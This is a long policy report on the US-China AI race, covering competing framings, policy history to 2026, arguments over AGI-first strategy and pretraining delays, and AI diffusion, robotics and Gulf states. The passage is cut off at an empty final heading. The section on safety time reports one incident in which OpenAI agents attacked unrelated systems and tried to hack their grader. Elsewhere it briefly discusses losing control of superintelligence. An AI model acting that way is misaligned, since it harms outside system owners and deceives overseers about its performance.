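# The US-China AI Race: How It Is Argued, How It Is Measured, and Where the Gulf States Stand

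## What the race claim says and where it came from

Many officials, company executives and analysts describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. They claim that states, above all these two, are competing to be first or furthest ahead in AI. They also claim that coming first matters greatly, because a country that falls behind will be less secure, poorer or both. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the second. American and Chinese companies compete in many industries, and in most of them governments do not treat the result as a question of national survival.

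The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, by stating that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It is less clear what would count as winning, because people who talk of an AI race have at least three different contests in mind.

### Some terms

Today's AI systems run on specialised chips. America's Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Compute is the computing power these chips supply. Developers need it to train a model, which means doing a very long calculation that sets the model's internal numbers (its weights), and then to run the model for users. Analysts often measure compute in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

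A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so an unchanged model can drop behind the frontier within months. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. The Trump administration wrote in its 2025 plan that many businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to a closed vendor, and that open models could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the researcher Caleb Withers comments on this passage that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

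Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even humanity's combined intelligence.

### Three kinds of race

In the race claim, the finish line is AGI or superintelligence, and whoever reaches it first wins. Amadori and colleagues call the reasoning behind this the "dominance doctrine", and it goes roughly as follows. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress no longer depends on the supply of human experts and speeds up, so a developer who gets there slightly ahead sees the gap widen. The leader's AI also designs new weapons and defences, and eventually the leader holds a decisive strategic advantage,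 a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If this is right, second place is worth little and a few months could decide the outcome. Its proponents also assume that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence largely share the doctrine's forecast of how fast AI will advance, but conclude that such a race could end with no human winner.

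In an arms race, by contrast, two states build up a class of weapon, each reacting to the other's stock for fear of being outmatched, and the process can go on for decades without a finish. The usual model is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, and many people apply it to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy and society, while a nuclear weapon is only a weapon.

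The objection also rests on how AI differs from weapons. The same model can draft a contract, find a software flaw or sort satellite photographs, so a country can infer little about its rival's military intentions from growth in the rival's AI capacity. Neither side can easily assess the other's capacity, either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Many of the benefits one country gets from AI, such as faster reading of scans in Shanghai hospitals, also do not harm the other.

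Still, the scholars whom Hatz reviews accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military uses of AI. Some have modeled this mixed case. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma (in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe) with features of a patent race, where being first brings a reward and nobody knows how close the others are. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

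In November 2026, President Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement is a form of arms control that applies to the military contest and does not limit AGI research or the sale of AI services.

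The remaining meaning is an open-ended rivalry for markets and influence, in which each country wants others to build on its chips, models and technical standards. The introduction to the 2025 plan, in the CNAS edition, states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and the administration says it aims to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world. Market shares rise and fall, and a country in second place can still do well. Success also depends on customers, and Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, commented that calling for dominance is hard to reconcile with asking allies to rely on American technology, since foreign governments already worry about their dependence on US cloud companies.

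In practice, people switch between the three. The 2025 plan compares the AI race to the space race, which most Americans remember as having a finish line on the Moon, but much of the plan concerns market share and standards. When The Hill asked outside observers about the plan that month, they compared the competition to both the arms race and the space race.

Shifting between these meanings matters because they point to different policies, most clearly on chips. If there is a finish line, every advanced chip sold to China helps it get there sooner. If the contest is for markets, refusing to sell may only send the customer to a Chinese supplier. If it is an arms race, both sides might gain from limits that each can verify. Someone who uses the urgency of a finish line to argue for promoting exports therefore needs to explain which race they mean and why the policy follows.

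### How the framing developed, 2017 to 2026

An early landmark is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage" for China, with goals for three dates.

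| Year | Goal for technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at the world's leading level, with China as the primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

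The common statement that China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030 is based on the plan's goal for that year. This is a fair reading, but the goals concern scientific standing, the size of an industry and the use of AI in factories, medicine, cities and national defence. None of them mentions AGI. The State Council also conceded that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it presented the plan partly as a response to those countries' existing national AI strategies. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a companion brief by the plan's translators, described the document as "packed with vagaries and grandiose ambitions", as such central plans typically are, but insisted that it also contained real signals about policy.

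In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. In October the administration introduced export controls that required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened these controls in 2023. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, describes them as the core of Biden's effort to protect the American position. The effort was broadest in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Framework, a proposal to regulate access to compute around the world. The proposal angered allies, and President Trump rescinded it within months.

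The idea that the AI race has a finish line entered advice to Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. For the AI version, the commissioners proposed multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed a "DX" rating for the goods the project would need, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

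Their definition of AGI was unusually demanding. It required systems to be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and able to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what Amadori and colleagues call superintelligence. One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, explained the reasoning to Axios (2025), saying that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, with the space race and the Apollo programme as precedents. Much of the case for urgency depends on the factual question of whether "everyone" includes the Chinese government.

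Two months later a Chinese company made the contest look much closer. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a firm in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time on mathematics and programming tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. People on opposite sides used R1 to support their arguments. Some said it showed that export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay that Amadori and colleagues quote that companies in democracies needed better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and that a temporary lead might be turned into a durable one.

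The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation with fewer regulations, more data centres and power plants, and diplomacy and security. CNAS's Egan sees the third as a shift from restricting American technology abroad to promoting it. The shift was only partial, since the *America's AI Action Plan* page lists both exporting American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls under that pillar.

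By 2026 the race had also become part of an argument among Americans about whether to slow down AI development. In July Trump said that the country had to stay ahead of China in AI, which he said would matter more in the long run than the internet (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed that stronger safety measures were necessary. Trump replied on social media with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown. *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the post with a poll in which 61% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their own community. So the slogan's immediate targets were Amodei, whom Trump named, and American voters who opposed data centres near them.

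Less than two weeks after that post, Trump and Xi agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If that usage spreads, it will add to the confusion, because the term for the race's finish line would also cover every chatbot and factory robot.

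### Why the Gulf states come into it

The United States and China cannot supply everything their AI competition needs, or at least not as fast as their companies would like. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have state funds with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest, abundant energy, and land on which a government can approve a data centre quickly. Their energy matters a good deal because, as the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* says, American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The Gulf governments are also close to both rivals. They rely on the United States for arms and military protection, sell much of their oil to China, and have bought Chinese telecoms equipment. American officials therefore see them both as a source of money and electricity for American AI and as a route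 by which restricted chips might reach China. The large chip deals that Washington announced with them in 2025 grew out of both considerations.

### The positions and the questions between them

Four positions recur in the debate over the race. The first is that the United States must reach advanced AI before China does, because the winner could gain lasting power over everyone else. The second is that the real contest is over use and exports, and that the country that puts AI to work most widely, at home and abroad, will come out ahead. The third is that the race description is inaccurate, dangerous or convenient for the companies that lobby with it. Rendall and colleagues hold this view and warn that a country that races may be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. The fourth is that other countries' money, energy and choice of partners help decide the outcome,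 although its supporters disagree about whether these countries are partners, swing states able to tip the balance, or dependents.

Evidence can at least narrow much of the disagreement. Who is ahead depends on whether one counts research papers, investment, chips or model quality. The leader may not stay ahead, since rivals can copy or steal its work, or catch up on their own. It is also uncertain whether China is pursuing the same goal as the United States; Rendall and colleagues judge that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and for Egypt with far less money, the practical question is how much choice they have once they depend on one side's chips.

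## The case for reaching advanced AI first

People who want the United States to reach AGI or superintelligence before China do not all argue in the same way, but most would accept something close to these five steps:

1. AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people is at most a few years away.
2. Such AI can also do AI research, so AI progress will speed up once it exists.
3. During that speed-up, a country a few months ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
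4. The world would be much worse off if an authoritarian government, above all China's, gained that advantage than if the United States did.
5. The United States should therefore keep its lead, chiefly by holding far more computing power than China.

Someone who doubts the third step can still want an American lead for ordinary military or commercial reasons. On that view, coming second would be a setback the United States could recover from.

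### Self-improving AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency that had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in the four years to June 2026, models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software inside the big AI developers.

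The second step follows from the first because coding is a large part of AI research. Researchers think of a change to a model, program it, test it, and decide what to try next. Few people have the skills for this, and they work at human speed. Once AI can do the whole cycle, a company can run many copies of its best AI researcher, and each improvement they make to the model makes the next set of copies better at research. Chips then become the main limit, although AI may ease that too by designing better ones.

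Amodei thinks an early form of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, has begun. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could not yet do all of that work without people but might be able to soon.

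A lead of a few months could then matter. If automated research were ten times as fast as human research, a three-month lead would amount to thirty months of progress at the old pace. But a rival with similar resources that follows the same path would reach the same point three months later. For the lead to last, the leader needs either an advantage the rival cannot match, such as more chips, or a way to use those three months to stop the rival.

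### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such an advantage could lead to what he calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" and no rival able to threaten it. Bostrom was writing about any project that might reach superintelligence first, whether run by a company or a government, and he did not recommend that the United States race.

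Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China, and explained how it could work even against a nuclear-armed country. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hit back after an attack. He expects AI to improve the sensors and targeting that missile defences need, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. AI-driven hacking might also disable the other side's weapons before it could launch them. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues collect, he writes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who propose deterrence instead of a race, still compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

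A country in that position could order every other AI project to stop, and enforce the order. Some proponents hope it would not have to. Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on building its own. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

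Many people who accept that AI will become very capable doubt this step. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite other analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and a country can lead in models while trailing in all of those.

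American officials usually make a weaker claim. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Steam engines and radar also shifted the balance of power, but neither gave any country permanent control of the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further at an event hosted by Breitbart in September 2026, where he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

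### Why an authoritarian winner would be worse

Proponents fear what the Chinese government could do both to other countries and to its own people. In his September essay, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He thinks that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, which he says American companies are carefully working to prevent. If the Chinese projects kept control, he adds, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

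The domestic danger is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators today depend on police, soldiers and censors, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. AI systems could do much of their work and would not need persuading. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Anthropic similarly said in a May 2026 policy paper that AI would soon be powerful enough for governments to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale.

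Politicians in both American parties accept this step. Fox Business, in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that its AGI would seek to "surveil and suppress us at every turn". (Whether China is in fact pursuing AGI in this way is a separate question, on which the evidence is mixed.)

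The comparison assumes that the United States would use overwhelming power better than China would, and would keep doing so. That depends on whether courts, elections and a free press would still restrain a president or a company that controlled superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the winning state could even remain stable internally. The comparison also assumes that American developers would stay in control of their systems. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, did not take this for granted when he testified to the House. He warned of an existential crisis if "any nation" developed superintelligence under current conditions, though he was most worried about a hostile one (Beall, 2025).

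### Holding more chips, and disagreements about how

Compute is central to the policy because the United States can limit China's access to it. Ideas spread through published papers and people change jobs, but few companies can make advanced chips, and most of them are in the United States or allied countries. If AI does the research, chips also determine how many AI researchers a country can run. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Biden administration had introduced the chip controls, and its national security adviser had called for as large a lead as possible, but Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told the senators that it had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

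American companies already spend far more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone.

People who agree that America must win disagree sharply about whether to sell China chips. In his September essay, Amodei urged the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Trump administration has been less restrictive. In May 2026 Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing was willing to discuss limits on AI at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to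 Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). At about the same time, Lawder reported, the government had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said that he knew nothing about the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. The usual arguments for selling assume a contest for markets, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that a few months could decide everything.

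They also disagree about regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety rules, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent also stressed staying ahead, but wanted AI labs held accountable for what they create. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays both remarks from Reuters. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Amodei shares their fear of a Chinese lead, but wants laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies let AI improve AI.

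Some people who make this case have money at stake. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan cites, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition is a reason to check the company's factual claims, though it does not make them false.

### Which steps evidence can settle

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. Aschenbrenner's predicted date is only a year away, so his forecast can soon be checked, if people can agree on what counts as AGI.

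Researchers can also measure whether AI speeds up AI research, although much of the evidence is inside the companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, mainly to check safety practices. These evaluators could also check what the companies say about AI self-improvement.

At least one prediction of a lasting lead can now start to be checked. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In November 2026, Amodei wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A lead that large may still emerge, but none has so far.

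Nobody can observe a decisive strategic advantage before someone has one, but military analysts can study parts of the claim, such as whether AI makes submarines easier to find, and economists can count chips and track how quickly rivals catch up. No measurement will settle how much worse Chinese dominance would be than American dominance. Officials also don't agree on what winning means. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said at a Washington conference in September 2025 that the United States needed a "metric for winning".

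### A lead as time for safety

Another argument for a lead is that it gives a developer time to work on safety, even if it brings no decisive advantage. A developer that stops to fix a dangerous model loses its place if a rival is close behind, but one that is a year ahead can use part of that year for safety. According to Bauschard's account of the September essay, Amodei applies this reasoning to countries and thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

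Amodei also thinks extra time is worth more than it used to be. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for one, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. By 2026 they were showing it. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could allow researchers to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

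Amodei sees chip controls and a slowdown as complementary, because the further behind China is, the more American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Chinese commentators see a contradiction. The technology policy observer Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The objection has some practical merit, because the safety plan eventually needs China's agreement and the controls make that agreement harder to get.

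It needs that agreement because the American lead is too short. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States could use up all of it and still not gain the year or two he hopes for. A single company could gain even less time, because its American competitors are only a few months behind.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic chose to give up some of its lead in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security around its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called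 six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Better security also helps preserve a lead, since a rival that steals the weights gets the model without training it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The group's staff do not oppose delay in general, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their proposal to put off superintelligence until 2040.

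The group expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the rule would delay superintelligence.

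| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These are projections from one model, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide. The figures for the longer wait also assume that companies apply it to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the projections suggest that Anthropic's pretraining delay barely reduced the United States' lead over China and gave the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. Anthropic still gets the full six weeks to work on security and alignment before training starts, and the figure of 2 to 3 days does not measure the value of that work.

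A 60-day wait would reduce the American lead more. If American companies observed it and Chinese companies did not, a four-month delay would use up at least a third of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

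## The case for competing on use and exports instead

Many people agree that the United States and China are rivals in AI but think the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely at home, or the one whose chips, cloud services and models the rest of the world uses. They doubt that the first country to build AGI will win. Scholars call the spread of a technology into everyday use "diffusion".

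The domestic and export versions often appear in the same speech, but a country could achieve one without the other. It could fill its factories and hospitals with foreign AI and export none, or sell AI to everyone while its own firms barely use it. The two goals also call for different policies. People worried about domestic use will want more trained engineers and more public trust, while those worried about exports will want trade finance and permission to sell chips.

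### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, provided the theory behind the domestic version in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that such a technology matters only once it reaches its potential users, who work in nearly every sector of the economy. Earlier theorists explained the rise of great powers by who dominated the new industries of the day, such as textiles or chemicals, whereas Ding looks at which economy adopted the general-purpose technology fastest.

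Ding's best-known case is the late nineteenth century. Germany had the best chemists and dominated the dye industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms in many industries adopted because the country trained so many mechanical engineers. A later example is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where businesses made wider use of computers. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), Ding pointed to education and training as the institutions that most help technology spread.

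Ding does not think China is winning by this standard. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast transcript, he calls China "still very much a fast follower" in AI. According to Lawfare, an earlier paper of his found that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. The United States has more universities than China that can train AI engineers to a decent standard. Ding concludes in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that the United States should concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to technology. He recommends training AI engineers at more places and helping small and medium-sized firms use AI.

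Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was about long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. There have been only a few industrial revolutions to learn from, and none involved a new technology that could do its own research.

### Is China ahead on deployment?

More recent writers have applied Ding's standard and mostly reached the opposite conclusion about which country meets it. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that models close to the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, logistics, health care and finance. They think what matters is how many workplaces use the models, and that China "may already be years ahead" on this measure. They cite 18 fully automated port terminals in China, with 27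 more under construction, and 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek. They write that only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have built AI into their work.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A hospital that uses DeepSeek may use it for diagnosis or only for paperwork. Klaassen and McDonald describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as treating thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy, but both the patients and the doctors in the 2024 project were simulated.

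Klaassen and McDonald attribute much of the gap to trust. In a 2025 survey by the public-relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald do not want Western governments to copy China, whose rapid adoption they attribute partly to weak protection of privacy and civil liberties. They recommend outside testing of AI systems and help for workers who lose their jobs, arguing that people who distrust a technology will resist it.

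Three similar arguments appear in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu think AGI has distracted American technology firms while China works on near-term applications. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at Lawfare, want the United States to move closer to China's approach. Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line".

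Gray and Gary, writing for CSIS, accept that the two countries are heading in different directions, but they warn that contrasting American AGI with Chinese applications leaves out harder questions. One is whether China is better at diffusion. Its government promotes diffusion through a programme called "AI+", but Chinese firms have been slow to move to cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and update AI across the economy. American firms are further along, but access to AI does not guarantee that they will find a profitable use for it. Gray and Gary also ask whether Chinese subsidies and American stock markets are directing money to profitable uses.

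Surveys differ on whether China or the United States is ahead in using AI. In July 2024, a survey by the software firm SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones, although a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. In March 2025, the consultancy McKinsey found almost no difference between Greater China, at 56%, and North America, at 57%. Microsoft's figures for individuals showed the United States with a clear lead.

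### AI use by country

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The UAE ranked first in the second quarter of 2026 with 73.3%, compared with 64.3% in Singapore and 18.8% worldwide, according to a Thai news report by InfoQuest (2026). Saudi Arabia rose from 30th to 25th. The United States stayed 21st with 33.0%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table gives earlier figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

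| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7% | 26.2% | 29.4% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

The UAE leads the world in the share of people using AI, which shows that a country can be first in use without being first in invention. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits an early start, including a national AI strategy and a minister for AI in 2017. But the UAE has a small population, and the ranking changes when users are counted in absolute numbers. Although the United States has a higher share of users than China, CSIS calculates from Microsoft's figures for early 2025 that China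 had about 150 million working-age users and the United States about 58 million.

The Chinese figure is also among the least reliable. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft starts with anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for people who use other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in parts of China. The Chinese share rose by only 0.1 points in a quarter when South Korea's rose by 6.4, so either Chinese adoption nearly stalled or Microsoft's data miss much of it.

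The measure also counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with AI all day. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Microsoft's figure for the United States rose by less than two points between the first and second quarters. Microsoft's measure does not count a camera that uses AI to spot faulty parts on a production line, although Klaassen and McDonald have this sort of use in mind.

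### Factory robots

People who think China is ahead often cite its use of industrial robots. Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). American factories installed about 38,000. At the end of 2024, China had just over 2 million robots in operation and the United States had about 394,000.

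China also has far more factory workers, so comparisons usually use robot density, the number of working robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In June 2026 the IFR reported a density of 307 in the United States, 166 in China, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. China is a little above the world average of 152, according to the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

Klaassen and McDonald write that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density. They may have relied on an older IFR ranking that assumed a much smaller Chinese workforce. Dividing China's 2 million robots by their own estimate of 105 million manufacturing workers gives about 190 robots per 10,000 workers. Even so, China is adding robots about nine times as fast as the United States, and Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025.

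Robot numbers are only a rough guide to AI use. Many industrial robots are arms that repeat a fixed series of movements, as they did long before modern AI. The figures don't show how many of the machines use AI now, but they do show that Chinese manufacturers are good at installing new machinery, which should help them when robots come with better AI.

### Selling the American "stack"

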